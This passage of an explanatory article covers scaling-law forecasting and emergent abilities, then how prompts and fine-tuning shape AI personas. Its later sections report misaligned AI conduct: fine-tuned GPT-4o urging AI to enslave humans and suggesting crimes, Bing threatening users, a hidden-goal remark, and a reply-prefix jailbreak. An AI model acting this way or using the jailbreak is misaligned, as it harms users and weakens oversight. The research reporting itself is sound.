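Here $D$ is the number of fresh tokens, $D'$ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a fresh token that each of the $D'$ tokens is worth. Their fit implies that for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, repeating the corpus endlessly helps at most as much as adding about four more corpora of fresh text. For 7 billion parameters, the limit would be about one and a half corpora, though a model of that size is far larger than any they trained. A developer who counted every repeated token as fresh would forecast too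 low a loss.

Predictions of loss can be very accurate with fresh text and well-chosen trial runs. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using 300 times less compute than training the model took.

### Sudden gains and the choice of score

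In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Three-digit addition fits this definition, since GPT-3's accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between two model sizes. If such gains are truly sudden, researchers can't predict them by testing smaller models, as Ganguli and colleagues had warned.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness comes from the score. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. As Gadre and colleagues restate the argument, the probability of getting an answer of $\ell$ tokens exactly right is roughly

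$$P(\text{exact}) \approx e^{-\ell L}$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token. Take a sum whose answer has five digits, with one token per digit, and suppose that errors in different digits are independent:

| Probability of getting each digit right | Loss per digit (nats) | Probability of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 90% |

The model was already getting half the digits right at 3%, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that it had suddenly learned to add. The rise comes later and is steeper for longer answers. For a 20-digit answer, the three probabilities are about one in a million, 12% and 67%.

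In this example, a developer could forecast the jump by measuring the loss per digit in small models, extrapolating it to larger ones, and converting the result into a predicted share of exact answers. The jump still matters to an accountant, who can't use a total with one wrong digit. One wrong carry can spoil several digits, so real digit errors tend to occur together. The simple formula therefore usually underestimates the share of exact answers.

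The choice of score doesn't explain every sharp jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent.

### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared test scores with loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

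On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. A loss of 2.2 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about nine tokens.

If every model trains on the same amount of text, only those above a certain size reach a loss below 2.2, so a threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. But a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text, so the ability isn't limited to large models. Du and colleagues cite LLaMA-13B, which beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters, after training on more and better-filtered text.

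They then tested Schaeffer's explanation by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval in two smoother ways. One score was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which for a question with four options is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} (y_j - p_j)^2$$

where $p_j$ is the model's probability for option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and a model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither score showed any improvement over guessing until the loss reached the threshold.

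The Brier score did fall somewhat before that, but this need not be early progress, because a model can lower its score without learning the answer to any question. Suppose a model always gives a probability of 0.7 to option A and 0.1 to each of the other three, while the correct answers are spread evenly over the four. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it instead gives each option 0.25, the score falls to 0.75.

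This is good evidence that some sudden gains don't depend on a harsh score, but it covers only multiple-choice exams. GSM8K requires a worked solution in which every step usually has to be right, so its jump could still be partly due to harsh scoring, as in the five-digit example. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden gains on MMLU to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which would make the gains less impressive than they look. But Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, which suggests that format isn't the whole explanation. They think the two tests differ because of how hard their questions are.

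A threshold is also of limited use for forecasting. A developer whose models all had losses above 2.2 would have seen flat scores on GSM8K, with no indication of when they would start to rise. And that figure applies only to this tokenizer and mixture of text, so other developers can't use it to predict when their own models will improve.

### Averages and single tasks

Gadre and colleagues looked for a formula that would turn a forecast of the loss into a forecast of test results. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and found that the average error rate over 17 tasks followed

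$$\text{error} = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

with $\varepsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ fitted to the data. The formula for exact answers is a special case, with $\varepsilon = k = 1$ and $\gamma$ equal to the length of the answer. The team fitted the constants to smaller models and predicted the error rates of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

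| Prediction | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28.96 | 5.21 | 26.06 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01 | 14.39 | 16.55 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.80 | 8.44 | 1.92 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 79.58 | 25.73 | 81.96 |

Averaging helps because independent errors tend to cancel. If 17 forecasts were each off by about 20%, their average would be off by only about 5%. The actual averages were even more accurate, perhaps partly by luck. When the team left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

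The choice of tasks also made the forecast easier. The team kept only tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 percentage points above chance, which excluded abilities that appear only in larger models. They report that adding tasks with scores near chance doesn't invalidate the result, but an average can hide a sudden gain on one task.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had drawn their 17. They plotted the scores on each task against the loss and sorted the results into six patterns:

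- predictable: the score improves along a smooth curve that a simple formula fits
- inverse: the score gets worse as the loss falls
- nonmonotonic: the score changes direction, for example by rising and then falling
- noisy: the score improves, but with a lot of scatter
- trendless: the score shows no clear relation to the loss
- breakthrough: the score stays low, then rises steeply

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. This percentage may not hold more generally, because it comes from one collection of tasks and fairly small models. Larger models would probably show clearer trends on some of the hard tasks.

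Some of the irregularity also came from the experiments themselves. A second team tested ten of the same tasks, and the trend differed on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first team's experiments but rose smoothly in the second's, which offered more answer choices per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second team found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Developers should therefore check a trend in their own setup before relying on it.

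The relationship between loss and ability also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Researchers comparing models trained on different collections have to measure every model's loss on the same text. When they used web text from C4, models trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, the test of conversations about a passage, than models trained on C4 with the same loss. When they used computer code instead, the models trained on C4 did better at the same loss.

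### When equal loss means equal ability

The relation between loss and ability is much more regular when all the models learn from the same text. In 2025, Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, design or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their 2026 work on small models and call it the perplexity–capability correspondence. They also checked it for pre-norm and post-norm models, and on several tasks, such as ARC-Easy, the scores of both designs fell on a single curve when plotted against loss.

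This is consistent with Du and colleagues' results and with the reversal on CoQA, where the training text differed. A model that is good at code and poor at stories can have the same average loss as a model with the opposite strengths. Training on different text can easily produce two such models. Models trained on the same text are more likely to have learned roughly the same things when they reach the same average loss.

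The correspondence Du and colleagues found between loss and ability seems to conflict with the experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which models with nearly equal loss had representations of different quality. Du and colleagues point out that those models were close to the lowest possible loss, while large language models are far from it. Liu and colleagues also tested their models with linear probes, while Du and colleagues used only prompts. Nobody has shown that the correspondence still holds when loss is close to its minimum.

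Training loss is more useful for comparing models than for forecasting their abilities. A developer choosing between two designs for the same training text can pick the one that reaches a lower loss for the same cost, and expect it to be at least as capable. But they can't infer from this what a model will be able to do at a loss that no earlier model has reached.

### Chance differences between runs

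Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained up to 250 per size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

One task was addition, with the answer written backwards. Models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the 200 training runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, with few runs in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. On a related counting task, a curve drawn from one run per size could show a sudden jump or an almost straight line, depending on the random seed.

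A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a training run scores 95% if it finds the right method and 5% if it doesn't, and that the chance of finding it is 30% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 70% for a large one. The average scores over many runs rise steadily with size, from 32% to 50% to 68%. But a developer who trains one model of each size might see 5%, 5% and 95%, and conclude that the ability emerges in large models, while another might see 5%, 95% and 5%.

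There were also real thresholds. One-layer models never solved sums longer than those they had trained on, even when they were perfect on the training lengths. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, but most runs did not succeed until models were much deeper. A developer who trained a single three-layer model would probably have missed the ability.

The split didn't come from all-or-nothing scoring either, because it remained when the team measured the loss on the hardest token of each answer. They also found the split in a real language model. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they made 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B by replacing its last layers with different random numbers, and trained each version further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, one group of models scored near 0% because it never learned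 to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The distribution of general training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. All the versions of a model three times as large learned the format from the same mixture.

In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples underspecified the task because they fitted two rules. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The unicorn that can swim does move", the English rule gives "Does the unicorn that can swim move?", and the other gives "Can the unicorn that swim does move?" Most six-layer models followed the English rule every time, but some always followed the wrong one.

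Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast should give the probability that a run succeeds and the score a successful run would reach. Their models were small or partly reset, and developers of the largest models can't afford 80 runs to estimate such a probability. The chance of success rose with model size in most of these experiments, so luck may matter more for abilities that a large model can barely learn than for those it learns easily.

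### What changes inside a model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such jumps in Pythia, a family of public models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

In one test, a model read the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and had to predict 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten training runs, each with a different random seed, succeeded. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs. Whenever a model learned the task, the probability it gave the right digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

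The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one of them attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. To check that this caused the improvement, the researchers inserted the attention patterns from after the jump into the model from before it and changed nothing else. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads was enough to recover the improvement, so the earlier model had already learned the rest of what it needed.

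An artificial task suggests why such patterns are learned abruptly. The model read 16 random bits and had to predict new ones. Each new bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular earlier bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and attending to two of the right ones is no better than attending to none, because the answer still depends on the third. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the model found the right bits for one of the outputs. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

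The language tests were short and mostly used one example each, and no model had more than 410 million parameters. The experiment explains how models learn to copy and complete patterns, but it doesn't show that abilities such as solving maths word problems also depend on a few attention patterns.

### Why a smooth loss can hide sudden gains

One account combines these findings, though nobody has tested it as a whole. If a model learns tens of thousands of patterns at different moments, the average loss falls in steps too small to see. The model then improves steadily on a task that depends on thousands of these patterns, and its average score across many tasks also rises steadily, but the model improves suddenly on a task that depends on one or two patterns.

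Larger models tend to learn each pattern sooner, so a gain that is sudden in training can also look sudden when researchers compare models of different sizes. The random seed changes when the gain appears, so a single run is an unreliable guide for narrow tasks. Any of these gains looks sharper when a long answer is scored as correct only if all of it is correct. Schaeffer's explanation and Du's thresholds can therefore both be right, about different tasks or about different parts of the same jump.

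The account may also explain why Du and colleagues could predict scores from the loss while Zhao and colleagues found large differences between seeds. Du's datasets contain many varied questions, so chance differences in single skills largely cancel out. Zhao's tests each measured one skill, often in a model barely large enough to learn it.

### Forecasts with more information than the loss

Developers can improve a forecast by measuring the model's loss on correct answers to the task. They first predict how this loss will fall with more compute, and then how accuracy depends on the loss. In the five-digit example, this would show digit accuracy rising from 0.2 to 0.5 while the share of exact answers was still close to zero.

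The method is limited to tasks with known answers, and it usually requires models that already do better than chance. On MMLU, even the probability that models assigned to the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to 2.2.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from final answers to whole solutions in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They have a model read an expert's solution, and at each token they record how its predictions compare with the expert's text, for example whether the expert's token was the model's first choice. They then average these records, giving some tokens more weight than others. Suppose a model predicts two common words correctly but misses the rare word that names the right theorem. Its plain average is 67%, but if the common words have a weight of 0.1 each and the rare one 0.9, its weighted average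 is 18%.

The team combined 10 such statistics with 8 ways of weighting to get 80 measures. They used these to rank 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests in maths, science and programming. They fitted a combination of the measures on four of the tests, using 60% of the models, and then ranked all the models on the other two. The rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Loss on general web text reached only 0.36, and the best single measure chosen in the same way reached 0.54. The poor result for loss isn't surprising, because the link between loss and ability is only reliable when the training data is the same. These models came from six families with different training text and post-training.

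The method also forecast a model's later accuracy with half the error of existing methods, working from a point in training that had used 18 times less compute. It takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. But someone has to supply the solutions, which came from three other language models in the ranking experiment, and fitting the combined measure requires test scores from other tasks.

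Developers can also look inside the model for an early sign of an ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) does this for the copying ability that Baherwani and colleagues studied. To continue a repeated sequence, a model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The model must first develop an attention head that attends to the previous token, so the appearance of that head can serve as a warning.

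Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the seed. They learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). The best rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but only 50 steps in advance, when the change had practically begun.

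He then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new models. For a warning at step 5,000, for example, the rule predicted that the ability would appear between steps 5,825 and 6,125. It was right for all 10 models with a different design and for 9 out of 10 with a different language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability. Across 80 runs, a better rule was that the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the warning. This rule allowed a wider range, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning, or steps 5,550 to 6,800 for a warning at step 5,000. All five models in a further test fell within that range.

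The warning could also be false. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the warning appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. To remove these false alarms, he had to also require an early sign of copying in the model's output.

Howe's paper is a single-author preprint and names no journal or conference that has reviewed it. He registered his predictions in his own public code repository. The paper covers one ability in very small models. The same warning sign came before copying in three families of public models, but we can't tell from those models whether it predicts differences between seeds. For most abilities that developers worry about, nobody knows what the early sign would be. A developer training a single very large model would also have no comparable runs in which the ability failed to appear, so they couldn't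 measure how often the warning is false.

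## Why does the same model behave so differently from one prompt to the next?

A base model learns from text by millions of people with different styles, knowledge and aims, and it continues a prompt as someone writing that kind of text would. The prompt therefore largely determines which style, knowledge and aims the reply reflects. The model also draws its words at random, so even the same prompt can produce different replies.

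### One question under three openings

Take the question "Is it safe to eat raw eggs?" and imagine it in three places:

- In a textbook on food hygiene, a base model would probably continue with a sentence about salmonella and a warning for pregnant women.
- In a forum thread where two bodybuilders have been trading insults, it might continue with "I've had three a day for twenty years, and you've obviously never lifted anything."
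- In a novel, where a girl puts the question to her grandmother, the old woman might crack an egg into a glass, drink it and change the subject.

All three are good predictions, and the same parameters produce them. The training loss rewards this dependence on the opening, because a model that gave the textbook's answer in the forum would predict forum text badly.

If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation and $a$ the kind of text, then

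$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid a, x)$$

Suppose the question on its own comes from an advice page 60% of the time, a forum 30% and a novel 10%. Advice pages answer "no" 90% of the time, forum posters 40% and characters in novels 50%. The probability of "no" is then $0.54 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.71$, or 71%. Adding "you idiot" to the question gives no information about eggs, but it changes the likely source. If those words follow the question on 0.1% of advice pages, in 5% of forum posts and in 1% of novels, the probability that the text comes from a forum rises to 90%, and the probability of "no" falls to 42%.

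A model with the lowest possible loss would give the same probabilities as this calculation, even if it did not carry out the calculation step by step.

### Rare replies

Even with a fixed prompt, a reply that has a 1% chance of appearing will probably turn up sooner or later. The chance that it appears at least once in 300 independent conversations is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} = 0.95$$

A tester who sees no bad replies in 300 conversations can be fairly confident that they occur in fewer than 1% of conversations. But if the rate is 0.1%, the same test has a 74% chance of finding none, and an assistant that holds a million conversations a day would give about 1,000 bad replies a day. Real users also send prompts the tester didn't try, some of which make a bad reply much more likely.

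A model that always picks the most likely next token gives the same reply whenever it gets the same prompt, but a small change to the prompt can still change the reply.

### Wording and format

Post-training makes a model answer most prompts as a helpful assistant, but this also depends on the prompt. Developers put each conversation into a fixed layout that marks which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without that layout, it wrote the closing lines of a data file for a programming notebook instead of a poem, as though the request were text stored in the file. Claude Opus 4.5, given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, wrote many lines of Python, probably because programmers use that expression as a placeholder in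 code.

Less unusual changes to a prompt also affect behaviour. Adding examples of instruction-following to GPT-3's prompt narrowed InstructGPT's lead over it. Researchers now try to average out such effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked their models every test question in eight formats, combining four small variations, such as "Response:" in place of "Answer:", with both orders of the two possible answers.

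The first words of a reply can have a large effect on the rest because the model has to continue from them. Many attempts to get harmful instructions out of an assistant work by making its reply begin with something like "Sure, I'm happy to help you", because a refusal is unlikely to follow that opening.

### Models as players of characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing this behaviour as role-play, which avoids treating the model as a person. A chat system built on a base model starts from a hidden prompt that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model continues the text as that character would speak. The conversation adds to the description and can override it, so a user may lead the system to play a character its designers never intended. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened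 some users and told others that it loved them. It may have been imitating the rejected lovers and rogue computers that are common in novels and films.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as it writes, whereas an actor chooses a part in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The model agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no to each question. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. They add that a hidden monologue in which the model writes the object down would remove the effect. Today's reasoning models write such text before they answer, so they may well name the same object each time.

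The idea also gives a practical way to sort false statements by cause. If a model is making things up, generating the reply several times should produce widely different answers. If it has learned something false or out of date, the answers should agree. A model playing a deceiver might also give consistent answers within one conversation, but they should change from one listener to another, just as a dishonest car dealer lies about the mileage only to a buyer who doesn't know it.

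Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they said it was unclear how reinforcement learning affected their explanation. They also didn't find the explanation reassuring, because if a model with access to a bank account sends someone's money away, the victim still loses the money even if the model was only playing a thief.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Fine-tuning can change the character a model plays, sometimes far beyond the subject of the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with code, and even argued that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. (The term has no connection with the emergent abilities of large models.)

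*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The harm therefore came from training the model to write insecure code without a good reason. The effect also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with a harmful request. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the fine-tuned models can still refuse such requests while behaving worse in open-ended conversation.

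Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and showed that code wasn't essential. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The version trained on bad car advice answered a user who needed money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, even though a reward is only a number, with no malicious text to copy.

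The team looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity inside a language model as a combination of a few features from a very large set, here 2.1 million. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 that had become most active, and tested each one by adding it to the original model's activity. Ten features controlled the malicious behaviour best. The most powerful, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on ordinary web text that quoted morally dubious characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

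Wang and colleagues infer that pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes the model more likely to write as the characters who would give it, because this lowers the loss on the training examples. Those characters also have opinions about crime and power, so the model's answers on those subjects change too. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the text they wrote before answering.

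*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding a model's safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

The misalignment was easy to reverse, whatever its cause. After just 35 more training steps on secure code, 0.1% of the insecure-code model's replies were misaligned. When the further training used correct health advice instead, the figure was 0.5%.

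### Where the bad characters come from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models and then traced the features back to web text. They fine-tuned each model on harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and collected 30 replies to each of eight questions. Between 17% and 35% of the replies were misaligned. When the models were fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields, at most 0.42% were misaligned, or one reply in 240. Even the models trained on harmful advice gave acceptable or incoherent replies most of the time, so a single conversation with one of them could easily have seemed normal.

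Strengthening a single feature in an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's replies misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning had. The feature is normally active when users try to switch an assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

The team then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most strongly, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make a model malicious, which is surprising if the features came from text like this. Fine-tuning did make a model malicious when a language model had first turned the same content into questions and answers. Either the question-and-answer form matters or something in the way language models write does. A story about a villain may teach a model about villains, while a cruel answer to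 a user's question teaches it about the assistant. Vetter and colleagues' results don't establish this, but the next account would predict it.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic combine these ideas in what they call the persona selection model. They propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, such as real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. They don't claim the idea is new, and they cite Shanahan and colleagues among its sources.

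On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. Training on a reply favours the kinds of character who would have given it:

$$P(a \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid a)\,P(a)$$

Suppose a model starts with 95% of its weight on a careful assistant, 4% on a careless one and 1% on a malicious one. The careless and malicious assistants would write the insecure code equally often, and the careful one almost never. After fine-tuning on that code, the careful assistant has almost no weight left, the careless one has 80% and the malicious one has 20%. The malicious assistant's weight has grown twentyfold, even though carelessness is still the more likely explanation of the code.

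The account explains some otherwise odd results. Researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it then said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Another team trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Training on the insecure-code examples no longer makes a model malicious if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The replies are the same, but a helpful assistant could now have written them. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

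Assistants also resemble characters from their training text in ways that developers probably never rewarded. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI.

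Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Helpful professionals are close to the Assistant's end. The same direction exists in the base models, before any post-training.

Marks and colleagues also use this account to advise developers. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep certain instructions secret. It could train the assistant either to deny knowing them or to say that it can't reveal them. Both answers keep the secret, but only a liar would deny knowing the instructions, so they expect that training on the denial would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

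### How complete is the account?

A sceptic could object that the persona selection model mostly explains results people already knew. If fine-tuning on insecure code had only made models sloppy, the account could have explained that too, since far more programmers are careless than malicious. In the example above, lowering the malicious character's starting weight from 1% to 0.01% would leave it with only 0.25% after fine-tuning, and nobody knows the real weights. The objection is weaker for the old bird names, which point clearly to the nineteenth century. In general, the account seems better at predicting the direction of a change than its size.

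Marks and colleagues discuss evidence that seems to conflict with their view that the model is portraying a character. Models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. No human character behaves like this. The researchers answer that the model fails to portray the Assistant accurately, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a competent chemist. This is plausible, but it makes their view harder to refute, because any inhuman behaviour could be explained as a failed portrayal.

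Researchers are unsure whether a model has goals beyond those of the Assistant character it plays. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that only pretends to be the character. Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, a model might be able to write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to write as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Users would be misled, but a check for signs of lying might find nothing, because Bob really doesn't know about those Olympics.

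One experiment shows that post-training also affects what a model writes for characters other than the Assistant. A prompt described a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose and one it tends to avoid, working out how to poison a city's water. The user would flip a coin to decide between them, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model clearly favoured its preferred tasks, while the base model typically gave both results about equal probability. This rules out the view that a post-trained model is purely a predictor of text. It is consistent with the model having preferences of its own, but also with the Assistant's traits having spread to the other characters.

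The most important doubt about the persona explanation concerns heavy reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random parameters can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone. They have read no text, so their pursuit of a goal can't come from a persona. If developers use a growing share of their compute to reward success at long tasks, models may acquire goal-directed behaviour in the same way. Alternatively, the Assistant persona might remain but change so much that it no longer resembles anyone in the training text, and knowing that text would then be of little help in predicting its behaviour.

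Marks and colleagues reply that reusing characters is an easy way for a network to fit its post-training, much as evolution adapted one forelimb into wings and flippers. Their impression, which they have not measured, is that the account did not become a noticeably worse guide when post-training grew substantially in 2025. They still expect that far more post-training would give other kinds of agency more opportunity to develop. *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement from Anthropic, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that they explain everything or will continue to explain as much.

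### Changing what a model reads about AI

If an assistant draws on the AI characters in its training text, changing those characters should change the assistant. Tice and colleagues tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most documents about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

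The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as making a successor system loyal to the AI's own aims. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

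| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents (%) | Held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% hardly shows a leaning towards misconduct. The harmful documents had a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the held-out questions. The good documents had a large effect on both, and their effect on the held-out questions suggests that the model learned more than a list of answers.

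All four models then went through the same post-training, with fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and further training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 points to 25, though the two tests used different prompts. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which a simple version of the theory would not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

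The timing of the good documents mattered less than one might expect. A model given them only in the last 1% of base-model training scored 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for one given them throughout. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The experiment shows that text about AI can influence an assistant's choices, but the models only picked between two written options and never had to act over many steps. Each model was trained only once, and none received the kind of reinforcement learning used for current reasoning models. Training on the good documents also did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

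### What the data adds to the loss

The synthetic documents made up too little of the training text to affect the average loss much, yet changing which documents were used shifted the misalignment score by 36 points. Similarly, the fine-tuning loss measures how closely a model imitates its examples, regardless of whether the code in them is secure. To predict how else the model's behaviour will change, someone has to read the examples and consider what kind of person would write them.

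This question often points in the right direction, as it did with the bird names and the well-behaved AI. But it can also mislead. Stories about villains did not reliably produce a malicious assistant, and a model that had read more about badly behaved AI ended up better than the ordinary one. Knowing the data is therefore most useful for deciding what to test.

Examining the model's state before and during fine-tuning can make predictions more precise. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spreads unevenly across questions, and that a model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning could help predict how it would score afterwards. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code into correct code in various proportions. On the standard test, misaligned replies appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure, but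 the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%.

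## Is self-supervised learning less predictable than supervised or reinforcement learning?

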